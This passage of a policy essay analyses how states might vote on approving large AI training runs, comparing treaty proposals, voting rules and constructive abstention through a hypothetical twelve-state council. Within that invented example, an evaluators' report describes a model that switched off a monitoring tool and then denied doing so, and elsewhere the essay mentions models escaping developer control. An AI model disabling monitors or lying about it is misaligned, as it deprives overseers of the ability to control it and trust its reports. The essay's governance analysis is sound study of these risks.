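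Forethought's design for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) puts the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. States could therefore agree to a limit in principle and still disagree greatly about where to set it.

A fixed limit also loosens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs nine times the permitted computing power today would fit under the limit in two years, without anyone voting for it. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

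States could vote on whether to approve individual training runs above the limit on training, or on whether to raise that limit for everybody. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how states might raise it gradually, each time after meeting an agreed condition. Raising the limit is the larger step because it allows larger runs by developers whose plans nobody has examined.

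### What the states would have in front of them

The developer has to apply before training, so the states would be judging a model that does not exist yet. Under the MIRI draft, the developer's government submits the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing power to a technical body. Inspectors check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying behaviour.

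Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already have to write these. An AI developer's safety case would probably set out the abilities and risks the developer expects, and how it will test the model and protect it from theft.

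Much of this is forecasting. The best hard evidence would probably come from tests on the developer's earlier models, and even results from finished models can be overturned quickly. Finke describes a system whose developers, in work published in 2025, paid people to try to make it produce harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A council that voted on the first result would have had good reason to vote differently a week later.

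Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November from the institute's directors, who see "no reliable evidence" that these methods can keep more capable systems safe. If the directors are right, states will often be unable to prove or disprove a safety objection, meaning a state's reasoned claim that a proposed training run is too dangerous to approve.

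States could leave the judgement to a council of experts instead. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they may be more or less cautious than the experts, or more worried about particular risks such as mass unemployment. Companies have money at stake, so they would work hard to meet whatever condition the states set, whether or not it made their models safer. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could manufacture evidence of danger, for example by causing AI accidents on purpose.

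### Two governments decide

The MIRI draft leaves the main decisions to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions. The council can add members, but it is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly.

A training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either side can refuse or demand changes.

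The procedure for exceptions is more permissive. The technical body can authorise activities that its head, the Director-General, considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, even if they need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. An exception stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. This resembles the OSCE's silence procedure, except that the MIRI draft sets no deadline for objecting.

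The Director-General can also change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the Director-General cut the limit because a new training method had turned out to be dangerous, one government could restore the old limit a month later by withholding its agreement. A veto can therefore end an emergency cut, although it protects caution when states are deciding whether to raise a limit.

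Other parties to the treaty have no vote on any of this. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, and the council can invite some of them to join its debates. Amendments take effect once the council members agree. A country that disliked the result could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to put its larger clusters of AI chips under approved control or make them permanently unusable.

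The draft also requires consensus for surprise inspections of suspected sites, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Consensus-minus-one is meant to overcome this kind of obstruction, but Scher and colleagues do not adopt anything like it. They rely partly on each side's own intelligence services. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at everything) may sabotage or even bomb its computing facilities without a prior vote by the other states. The council then reviews the action.

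### Votes in proportion to money

Forethought bases its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to let it check that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

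Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that respect the limit share a further 10%, and the rest is for sale to new members, including companies, though companies do not get votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could approve or refuse a training run by itself.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty leaves this out. The listed major decisions include deploying a model and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not approving a training run. The allies would therefore have more influence over a model's release than over its creation. That helps little if the danger begins before release, for instance because the model escapes its developers'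 control during training or somebody steals it.

In the AGI project, the allies could not delay a training run. The original Intelsat gave America's partners slightly more protection, because the Europeans could together delay a decision on important matters, though not prevent it. According to Forethought's overview of voting rules, these decisions at first needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which required the support of at least one European member. After 60 days the extra share needed fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any Europeans.

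### National regulators, or everybody at once

Belfield's proposal begins with national regulators, who would first require notice of the largest training runs, then risk assessments, and in time could have to approve each run in advance. If they were not satisfied that the risk was low enough, the run should not go ahead.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that each country's rules met a common standard. A separate agreement, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs themselves.

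In this outline, states judge each other's regulators instead of each other's training runs. A government that generally trusted another state's regulator but thought it had made a terrible mistake about one model would have no obvious way to object.

Finke's scenario would give far more states a say. NATO's members and China sign a five-year agreement to limit computing power. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the limit, and all the parties have to agree to them. If they can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

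This makes deadlock risky for a cautious government. A state that held out for stricter conditions might end up with no limit at all unless the others agreed to an extension, whereas under the MIRI draft a veto would keep the existing limit in place indefinitely.

If unanimity proves too hard, Finke suggests, the parties could name a subset of themselves whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to letting the parties decide without a particular state. But unlike under consensus-minus-one, states outside the subset would lose their say even if they had done nothing wrong.

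The table sets out what each proposal requires.

| Proposal | Decision | Whose agreement it takes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| MIRI draft treaty | A lasting change to the limits | The United States and China | The old limits stay |
| International AGI project | A run above 10²⁷ FLOP | A majority of votes, which the United States has alone | The run does not start |
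| National approval | One of the largest runs | The national regulator | The run does not start |
| Five-year agreement | The conditions for raising the limit | All parties, or a named subset in the variant | The agreement ends unless the parties extend it |

Unlike constructive abstention, none of these decision rules lets a state abstain from an approval and not be bound by the result. Nor do any of them take away a state's vote for breaking the agreement. The nearest thing to an opt-out is leaving the agreement, which Finke would allow in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long.

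*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four, including the MIRI draft, require approval before training. The paper is about enforcement and does not examine how the approving authority would vote. But its findings matter for any vote, because a refusal achieves little if the developer can train the model in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to become the weakest point as dangerous training needs less computing power. Satellites can reliably find facilities with around 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones.

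### Where diplomacy stands

The most prominent current initiative is Britain's plan to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan in September 2026. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented Britain as an honest broker.

On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) covers the speech. He wants a deal in 2027, during the presidency, and has put international agreement ahead of an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

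The deal would be a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says it includes human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Independent checks could produce the sort of evidence a council of states would need, but checking a model is very different from voting on whether a company may train it.

A treaty like MIRI's is even further off. Scher and colleagues write in the 2026 conference version of their paper that the political will for it does not yet exist.

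### An invented council of twelve states

No real approval body exists, so this example is hypothetical. Twelve states have agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and have set up a council to decide on applications to exceed that limit. A larger run may not start without the council's approval. Two of the states, A and B, have companies that can train the most advanced models.

A company in A applies for permission to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All twelve governments receive a report by independent evaluators on the company's current model. In some long tasks, the model switched off a monitoring tool and then denied doing so. The evaluators cannot rule out that a larger model would do this without anyone noticing. The company replies that it has found the cause and will train the new model differently.

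Three states, C, E and I, find this reply unconvincing and consider the run too dangerous. They are sincere, have no AI companies to protect, and want nothing in exchange for their votes. The other nine would approve the run. B has an extra reason to approve it, because its company plans to apply next.

| State | Share of the twelve states' population | Frontier developer? | View of the application |
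|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | Yes, the applicant | In favour |
| B | 20% | Yes | In favour |
| C | 14% | No | Objects |
| D | 10% | No | In favour |
| E | 8% | No | Objects |
| F | 6% | No | In favour |
| G | 5% | No | In favour |
| H | 4% | No | In favour |
| I | 3% | No | Objects |
| J | 3% | No | In favour |
| K | 2% | No | In favour |
| L | 1% | No | In favour |

The objectors make up a quarter of the states and a quarter of the population, so they would fall short of a one-third limit like the EU's.

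How much the three states' objection matters depends almost entirely on which proposal the council has copied. If A and B alone made up an executive council, as the United States and China do in the MIRI draft, they could raise the limit together and the three would have no vote. If A held 52% of the votes, it could approve its own company's run over the objections of the other eleven. If the decision belonged to A's regulator, the council would not vote on the run. But if all twelve had to agree, as Finke proposes for the conditions for raising a limit, state I, with 3% of the population, could stop the run alone.

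## Whether a state can stand aside from the risks of an AI training run

Suppose the council of twelve adopts a rule like constructive abstention. State I, which thinks the proposed training run is too dangerous, could formally declare that it is standing aside, and would not have to endorse the run or help with it. The company in state A would then start training, and if the model escaped human control, state I would suffer like everybody else.

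Ireland was in a very different position when it abstained from arming Ukraine, because it wanted to avoid supplying weapons. Abstaining spares a state the burden of taking part in a decision but not the harm it may suffer when others carry it out, so the rule's value for scale-up approvals depends on how large the burden and the harm are.

### External costs and decision costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used external costs to compare voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. They define an external cost, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, as a loss caused by someone else's action that a person can neither prevent nor claim compensation for afterwards. Examples include a factory chimney that soils the neighbours' laundry and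 a tax that pays for services in another district without the taxpayer's agreement.

The more members have to agree to a decision, the lower the external cost each can expect. Under unanimity it falls to zero, since nobody would accept harm they could stop. Decision costs, meaning the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise as more members have to agree. They are modest while a group can ignore a member who asks too much and turn to another. Near unanimity, every member can hold out for the whole gain, and Buchanan and Tullock think the bargaining costs in a large group "might approach infinity".

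A member's best voting rule is to require agreement from the number of members, n, that minimizes C(n) + D(n), where C(n) is the external cost the member expects and D(n) is the decision cost. For ordinary public business, such as fire safety or mosquito control, this number is usually well short of unanimity. But when a decision could do a member severe damage, as a dangerous training run surely could, C(n) stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, and the member will want something close to a veto.

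Buchanan and Tullock note in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs are considered. An AI project in which one state holds 52% of the votes comes close to dictatorship.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply similar reasoning to states. They use the term "exploitation costs" for what Buchanan and Tullock call "external costs". According to Forethought's summary, they also consider how unevenly a decision's gains and losses fall, and how heavily governments discount the future. Both matter for AI approvals. The run would enrich a company in state A but none in state I. A veto would hurt a government politically at once, while a disaster may be years away, so the government may give the disaster too little weight.

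Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the total price rises with the square of the number bought. A state that cared intensely could then outweigh several that hardly cared. For AI approvals, this might simply favour A, which has a profitable company to pay for its votes.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that members don't know which side of later votes they will be on, and accept that their argument fails where permanent coalitions are easy to predict. This limitation matters even more here because the twelve states know from the start that A and B will apply and the other ten won't. A will therefore want a lenient rule and state I a strict one.

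The council could harm A too. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock describe a group of oil drillers who plan to limit their drilling by majority vote. A driller with better equipment than the rest might support limits in general but worry about the quotas the majority would choose. A is in much the same position, because it bears an external cost if the council refuses its application.

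Constructive abstention seems to avoid the trade-off between external costs and decision costs, because a state that abstains neither holds up the others nor has to take part. But abstaining protects the state only from harm that comes from taking part. Similarly, an economic model in *Flexible Integration* shows that letting members of a club such as the EU opt out works better when they differ a lot and the externality, the effect on those who stay out, is small. In that model the externality seems to be mainly a benefit that outsiders get for free, whereas state I is worried about harm. The result probably applies to harm too, because participants have little reason of their own to consider harm to outsiders.

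### Why the risk reaches states that take no part

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to study two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They treat a loss of control as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe, C, relative to it.

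On these figures, two states can agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to take it. A state that is certain to win if nothing goes wrong would, on average, gain 0.85 and lose 0.15C by going ahead, so it comes out ahead unless a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. A state that gets no share of the win would lose 0.15C and gain nothing.

This calculation leaves out the rivalry that Roussel and colleagues study, and their 15% figure is for a race to superintelligence, not for a single training run. But the asymmetry remains even at much lower risks. Their model has only two players, which they justify by how concentrated computing power and talent are, so it leaves out states like I.

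A training run could also harm other states even if the developer kept control of the AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes how a superpower that was falling behind might attack the leader's AI programme and start a highly destructive war. Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier developer, can do little by themselves to pressure the superpowers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of a conflict that might turn nuclear, and of a scenario in which AI wins the race and "all humanity loses". A formal declaration would not protect state I from any of these outcomes.

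### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A dissenting state can do three things:

- If it joins the decision, it bears the participation cost *c* and the external cost *e*.
- If it stands aside, it bears only *e*.
- If it vetoes, it bears neither, but pays a political cost *k*, such as lost goodwill or retaliation.

Without the option to stand aside, the state vetoes whenever *k* is less than *c* + *e*. With the option, it never joins, because standing aside is cheaper by *c*, and it vetoes only when *k* is less than *e*. The option therefore changes the outcome only when

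*e* < *k* < *c* + *e*

If *k* is below this range, the state vetoes even with the option. If *k* is above it, the state would have let the decision pass without the option, which only saves it *c*. The range is exactly *c* wide, however large *e* is.

| | *c* | *e* | *k* | The option changes the outcome if *k* is | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral state and arms aid | 8 | 1 | 4 | Between 1 and 9 | It stands aside instead of vetoing |
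| State I and the training run | 1 | 20 | 4 | Between 20 and 21 | It vetoes with or without the option |

A 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it 2,000 is enough to give State I an external cost *e* of 20. Its participation cost is small because the council wants only its yes vote. If State I put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, *e* would be only 0.2, and it would let the run go ahead with or without the option, but it would then hardly have a safety objection.

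If state I lost 30 instead of 4 by vetoing the run, it would let the run pass under either rule and would abstain only to avoid losing 1. The council could therefore record many abstentions even if the abstention rule had never changed a result.

The model keeps *k* fixed, although the option to abstain may itself make a veto more costly.

### If blocking the run is dangerous, or does not work

A state may believe that a run is dangerous but that delaying it would be worse. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, argues that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Forethought points out in its newsletter that a pause has large downsides if there is little risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals, and that it only postpones superintelligence. If the company in A is careful and has a reckless competitor outside the agreement, a veto could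 make the world less safe.

The loss from delay can be added to *k*. If delay adds 25 for state I, it loses 29 by vetoing and 21 by joining, so it would be right to let the run go ahead. But it would do so even without the option to stand aside, so the argument from delay supports approving the run but does little to support an abstention rule.

The objection to pausing alone has less force if the limit covers every serious competitor. Roussel and colleagues find that under some conditions, which they call Preemption, both states race despite the danger because each is more afraid of the other's head start. This is most likely when the two are nearly level. Under other conditions, which they call Trust, both would prefer to pause but each worries that the other won't. A refusal that left the same limit on A and B could ease that worry, but it would not restrain a developer in a thirteenth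 state that had not signed the agreement.

State I may also doubt that A would obey a refusal. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate what it does on AI. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* assumes more generally that nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a collective decision, and finds that unanimity is then often the best rule. That doesn't necessarily support a veto over training runs, since a refusal is also a decision that nobody could force A to obey.

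If state I thinks A will go ahead anyway with probability *q*, its loss from a veto is *k* + *qe*. The option to stand aside changes the outcome when *k* is between (1 − *q*)*e* and *c* + (1 − *q*)*e*. With *q* at 0.9, this range is 2 to 3. State I's *k* of 4 is now above the range, so it gives way under either rule.

Delay and disobedience both shift the range, but its width is still only *c*, the participation cost. Some AI decisions have a larger participation cost, which would widen the range.

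### AI decisions that a state can stay out of

| Decision | What a state avoids by staying out | What it may still face |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the data centre | Heavy use of its electricity, inspectors on its soil, the danger of becoming a target | The same run in another country |
| Supplying chips or equipment | Helping to build something it objects to | The same run, if the others can find another supplier |
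| Paying for a joint project | Its contribution | The project, with the others making up the money |
| Endorsing an approval | Having to defend the approval to its voters | An approval in the name of the whole council |
| Allowing the finished model at home | Harm from the model's use by its own residents | Harm from its use elsewhere |

Constructive abstention probably best fits deployment at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes middle powers as places that cannot regulate the creation of a model but have some control over its deployment. The EU's AI Act already keeps non-compliant systems out of its market, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, and other countries can still build and use them. If state I mainly feared that the model would give its patients bad medical advice, it could refuse to allow the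 model and let the other eleven go ahead. Refusing would give state I little protection from a model that its developers could no longer control.

Money matters less than it did for EU arms aid, because companies currently pay for the largest training runs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American companies' capital spending will exceed $700 billion in 2026. State I has no contribution to withhold from a run that a company pays for. If the twelve states financed a joint project, a right not to pay would suit a state that objected to the expense.

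Standing aside is harder for a state that supplies equipment, because some suppliers are nearly irreplaceable. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands abstained on a run and stopped supplying machines for it, its abstention could work as a veto. Stopping supply might also breach a duty not to impede the others, if the council had copied that part of the EU rule. The Netherlands would have to either keep supplying machines for a run it thought dangerous or block the run while officially letting it pass. EU sanctions put an abstaining state in a similar position.

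Some objections are about sovereignty, and exempting the states that raise them is safest when those states contribute least to the danger. A state without any large data centres might dislike having foreign inspectors on its territory, and the council could exempt it at little risk to anyone. But if A argued that no foreign council should decide what its companies train, and stood aside from the limit itself, the other eleven states would bear the risk from its training runs.

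### Who shares the benefits, and who pays for the damage

An abstaining state would also want to know what it would get if the run succeeded. *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?* (Kölliker, 2001) studied EU countries that stayed out of closer cooperation, and argued that whether they were drawn in later depended heavily on the type of good the cooperation produced. The theory of public goods distinguishes benefits that a group can keep for itself from those it can't. A company can easily refuse to serve a country, but nobody can confine a loss of control over an AI to the states that voted for the run. An abstaining state could therefore be denied the benefits while still being exposed to the risks.

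Most proposals would be more generous than that. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project that would share its benefits fairly among "participating member states". A state that joined the project but stood aside from one run would presumably still count as a participant, though other members might dispute this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a body that would spread the technology to societies that cannot afford to develop it. This body would share according to need, so a state that abstained should qualify as easily as one that voted yes.

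Other schemes use access as an incentive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses a plan that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a council went further and reserved some benefits for states that voted yes, an abstaining state would lose benefits worth *b*, and the range in the model would shrink to *c* − *b*. State I's participation cost is only 1, so losing even a small benefit would remove the range.

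Giving abstaining states a full share also has a drawback, because governments that were happy for the run to go ahead could abstain just to avoid endorsing it. If D and F did this alongside C and E, the four would make up a third of the states and 38% of the population. Under a one-third limit like the EU's, their abstentions would block the run even though D and F wanted it to go ahead.

Benefits are poor compensation for a safety objection. State I would receive them if the run went well and the danger it feared did not occur, but if it was right about the danger, there may be nothing to share.

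Liability raises two problems. The first is whether others could hold an abstaining state responsible for damage from the run. If an approval committed the whole council, as EU decisions commit the Union, a country outside the agreement might blame all twelve members, including the three that had warned against the run. The agreement would need to explicitly exempt abstaining states from liability.

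The second is whether state I could claim compensation from A. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a state that stands aside gives up its power to prevent the harm, so it would be fair to give it a right to compensation instead. Suppose A had to compensate only abstaining states, for 90% of any damage. State I's loss from standing aside would then be 2 instead of 20, and the option to stand aside would change the outcome for any *k* between 2 and 21. State I's *k* is 4, so it would stand aside and the run would go ahead. A would also have a good reason to be careful.

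Compensation could work for damage that A can afford, for example if the model disabled some hospitals' computers. States that favoured the run might also abstain, to get the insurance. But A could not compensate anybody for a permanent loss of human control, which is the danger that led state I to object.

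## What happens to a safety objection when the state that holds it abstains

With the numbers given for state I, a government that really feared the run would veto it, whether or not it could abstain. Real governments make that choice under pressure, though, and a respectable alternative to the veto may change what they do. A critic of the abstention rule could argue that a state that thinks a run unsafe would in effect take its objection out of the decision. The argument has four premises:

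1. An abstention does not count against approval unless enough other states abstain too.
2. Nobody has to answer the formal declaration.
3. The duty not to impede the decision may prevent the state from acting on its objection in other ways.
4. Once states can abstain, a veto looks unreasonable, so other governments press or pay objectors to abstain.

The claim about pressure matters most, because without that pressure a state that wanted to stop the run would vote no, and the option to abstain would do little harm.

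### Counting the abstentions

If the council of twelve copies the EU's one-third limit, abstentions defeat an approval only when they come from at least four states that together have at least a third of the population. So if only C, E and I abstain, the other nine approve the run and the company in A can start training.

| States that abstain | Number | Share of population | Does the run go ahead? |
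|---|---|---|---|
| C, E and I | 3 | 25% | Yes |
| C, E, I and L | 4 | 26% | Yes |
| C, E, F and I | 4 | 31% | Yes |
| C, E, F, I and K | 5 | 33% | Yes |
| C, D, E and I | 4 | 35% | No |

Only A, B and D are big enough to stop the run with a fourth abstention. A is the applicant and B's company plans to apply next, so in practice the abstention has to come from D. If D stays in favour, the objectors need at least two more states, and F and K together would not quite be enough.

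State I might still abstain and hope that enough others do the same to reach the limit. In the earlier model, it lost 4 by vetoing and 20 if the run went ahead. If abstaining carries no political penalty and the abstentions reach the limit with probability *p*, its expected loss from abstaining is 20(1 − *p*), which is less than 4 only if *p* is above 0.8. In general, abstaining is better than vetoing only if *p* exceeds 1 − *k*/*e*, so the more a state fears a run, the surer it must be that enough others will abstain. With D in favour, state I has no grounds for that much confidence.

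The effect of abstentions also depends on what happens when a proposal fails. On 16 November 2023, EU governments voted on whether to renew approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, while Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). Neither renewal nor rejection got the qualified majority it needed. EU law then required the European Commission to decide, according to its *Commission Daily News* (2023), and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years with some new restrictions.

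The abstentions helped deny glyphosate's renewal a majority, but the weedkiller was renewed anyway. In the council of twelve, a larger run may not start without approval, so abstentions that reach the limit do stop it. Each government that abstained on glyphosate can also still restrict its use on its own territory, a protection that would not be available to state I.

### What the state can still do afterwards

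Once C, E and I announce that they will abstain, A no longer needs their agreement and has little reason to answer their objections. Even if they cite the evaluators' finding that the current model switched off a monitoring tool, the company could leave its first reply unchanged.

The duty not to impede the decision might stop an abstaining state from using whatever influence it has outside the council. If E makes a component that the run needs, as the Netherlands makes lithography machines, it has what Scher and colleagues call "specific leverage over AI development", but it could hardly refuse to sell after abstaining.

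Campaigning against the run is harder to judge. Critical speeches would presumably be allowed, but a government might breach the duty if it urged the company's customers to leave or helped opponents of the run sue in A's courts. Cautious officials would avoid anything close to a breach, so the three governments might say less than the rule allows.

A careful drafter could solve most of this by exempting public criticism, the sharing of evidence and domestic bans on the finished model. But if the exemption also covered withholding supplies, E could stop the training run by itself.

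### Pressure to abstain

The eleven EU governments that wrote to Kaja Kallas in September 2026 asked for more abstentions in place of vetoes. On an AI council, A's diplomats could make the same request of state I, and it would sound moderate. The European Union treaty tells governments to respect the position of a state that has abstained with a formal declaration, but state I needs protection earlier, while it is still deciding whether to abstain.

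Events at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, show how governments may resort to abstaining when a powerful state pressures them. In April 2025 its members approved a draft framework that would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their emissions. In August four US cabinet secretaries warned the other members that the US would "not hesitate to retaliate" if its effort to defeat the framework failed (US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025)). On 10 October the US said it was considering visa restrictions, among other measures, against countries that supported the plan (Mcarthur's *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2025)).

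The following week Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the framework's adoption by a year. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had all supported the framework in April, abstained. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), an account by CIMAC, an engine industry association. If nine of the abstaining countries had voted against the motion, it would have failed.

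CIMAC describes unprecedented lobbying, but this does not prove that the threats influenced those four governments. Still, abstaining suits a government under such pressure, because it can tell the stronger side that it did not vote against them and tell its own voters that it did not give in.

The IMO's environment committee ended its latest session on 4 December 2026 without voting on the postponed framework, and the next talks, in April, will concern a new text (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments that abstained on the postponement may have helped to defeat a measure they had supported.

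The earlier model kept the political cost of a veto, *k*, at 4. Suppose the option to abstain makes a veto look so unreasonable that *k* rises to 8. State I, with an external cost of 20, still vetoes. But a state that estimates its external cost at 6, which would have vetoed under plain unanimity, now abstains. Its concern is not trivial, since an external cost of 6 is the expected loss from a 0.3% chance of losing 2,000 in a disaster. So the premise about pressure is probably true of moderate safety objections and less so of extreme ones.

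State I loses 4 by vetoing, 20 by abstaining and 21 by joining, so A would have to pay it more than 16 to abstain or more than 17 to vote yes. The option to abstain lowers the price by only 1, the cost of participating. A rich state can buy off an objector under any rule that includes a veto.

### Abstaining because one knows little

Abstaining can improve a decision, according to a well-known argument. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that poorly informed voters may do best to abstain and leave the choice to the better informed, even when voting is no burden to them.

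In their example, an electorate chooses between the status quo and an alternative that is either cheap or expensive. Everybody wants the alternative only if it is cheap. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that the alternative is expensive.

If the uninformed voters all vote for the status quo because it is probably better, one of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter who knows the alternative is cheap would do that, so an uninformed vote changes the result only when it is wrong. If the uninformed all voted for the alternative instead, each would rather vote for the status quo. If they abstain, the informed voters make the right decision.

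Feddersen and Pesendorfer extend this to electorates that include both partisans, who prefer one side whatever the facts, and independents, who have no fixed preference. They prove that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between the two sides would rather abstain than vote for either. Informed independents always vote for the right side, so the wrong side is more likely to be the one trailing by a single vote, and an uninformed vote is more likely to change the result in the wrong side's favor. In large elections, the option that a fully informed electorate would choose then almost always wins.

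Informed voters never abstain in this model, but on the council the state with the worrying evidence may be the one that abstains. Suppose state I's intelligence service learns that the monitoring problem in A has come back since the company claimed to have fixed it. The service cannot reveal its source, A applies pressure, and state I abstains. L, a tiny state with no AI experts, abstains because it has no opinion, and the two declarations look the same. A government that relied on the model would conclude that neither state knew much. It might also trust the yes votes of A and B, which have the most technical knowledge. But A and B also have companies that want to train, so they resemble the model's partisans.

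Twelve governments are also a small electorate. *The Swing Voter's Curse* gives voters a reason to defer when others are likely to know more, but *Aggregating Information by Voting* points out that in a small election a voter can reasonably expect to be among the best informed. If state I has real evidence, it has little reason to defer to the other states.

Conflicting interests weaken the argument further. Kim and Fey (2005) studied electorates in which voters want opposite things in the same circumstances. They found equilibria in which the minority's preferred option almost surely wins, leaving up to two-thirds of voters dissatisfied.

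### Abstentions as weak votes against

However, a one-third limit can make abstentions informative, because they then count against the proposal. *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* (Bouton, 2015) gives this as the main argument for constructive abstention. Under plain unanimity, a government with mildly bad news about a proposal can either block it or keep the news to itself. Governments that think strategically then let harmful proposals through too easily.

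To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a training run is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each of the twelve governments runs its own independent test, which is right 70% of the time. A government with a worrying result can change the outcome by voting no only if the other eleven vote yes. If those eleven vote according to their tests, all their results were reassuring, and the odds that the run is dangerous are only about 1 to 4,800, even counting the one worrying result. The government would then be sensible to ignore its own test. But every other government with a worrying result could reason the same way, so a run might pass unopposed even when half the tests gave worrying results.

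If governments can abstain, each can register a bad result without stopping the run alone. The odds that the run is safe are 7/3 raised to the power of the number of reassuring results minus the number of worrying ones:

| Worrying results out of twelve | Odds of danger against safety |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 to 4,800 |
| 2 | About 1 to 880 |
| 3 | About 1 to 160 |
| 4 | About 1 to 30 |
| 5 | About 1 to 5 |

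Four abstentions is the right limit for stopping a run if a disaster would be between 30 and 160 times as bad as a safe run would be good. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, two abstentions should be enough to stop the run. A limit of a third is therefore probably too high for the dangers that worry state I.

Later work supports the general result. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) shows that majority rules with a veto are better than the usual unanimous rules for some members and worse for none. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports an experiment with volunteers in which majority rule with a veto also did better.

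This is a serious reply to the claim that abstaining withdraws an objection, but it depends on conditions that an AI council might not meet. The governments in the example have independent tests, whereas the twelve states all receive the same evaluators' report and so would tend to make the same errors. The governments in the example also abstain only because of what they have found, and a government that abstains under pressure or to please its voters makes the count of abstentions unreliable. The EU's population test is a further problem, because it would let the run go ahead even if C, E, I and L all abstained over worrying results.

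### A recorded dissent and a traded veto

A safety objection can go unheard even when the state that holds it has a veto. Cyprus dropped its veto on the Belarus sanctions in exchange for a statement about Turkey. If state I dropped a veto in exchange for better trade terms with A, outsiders might never learn that it thought the run was unsafe.

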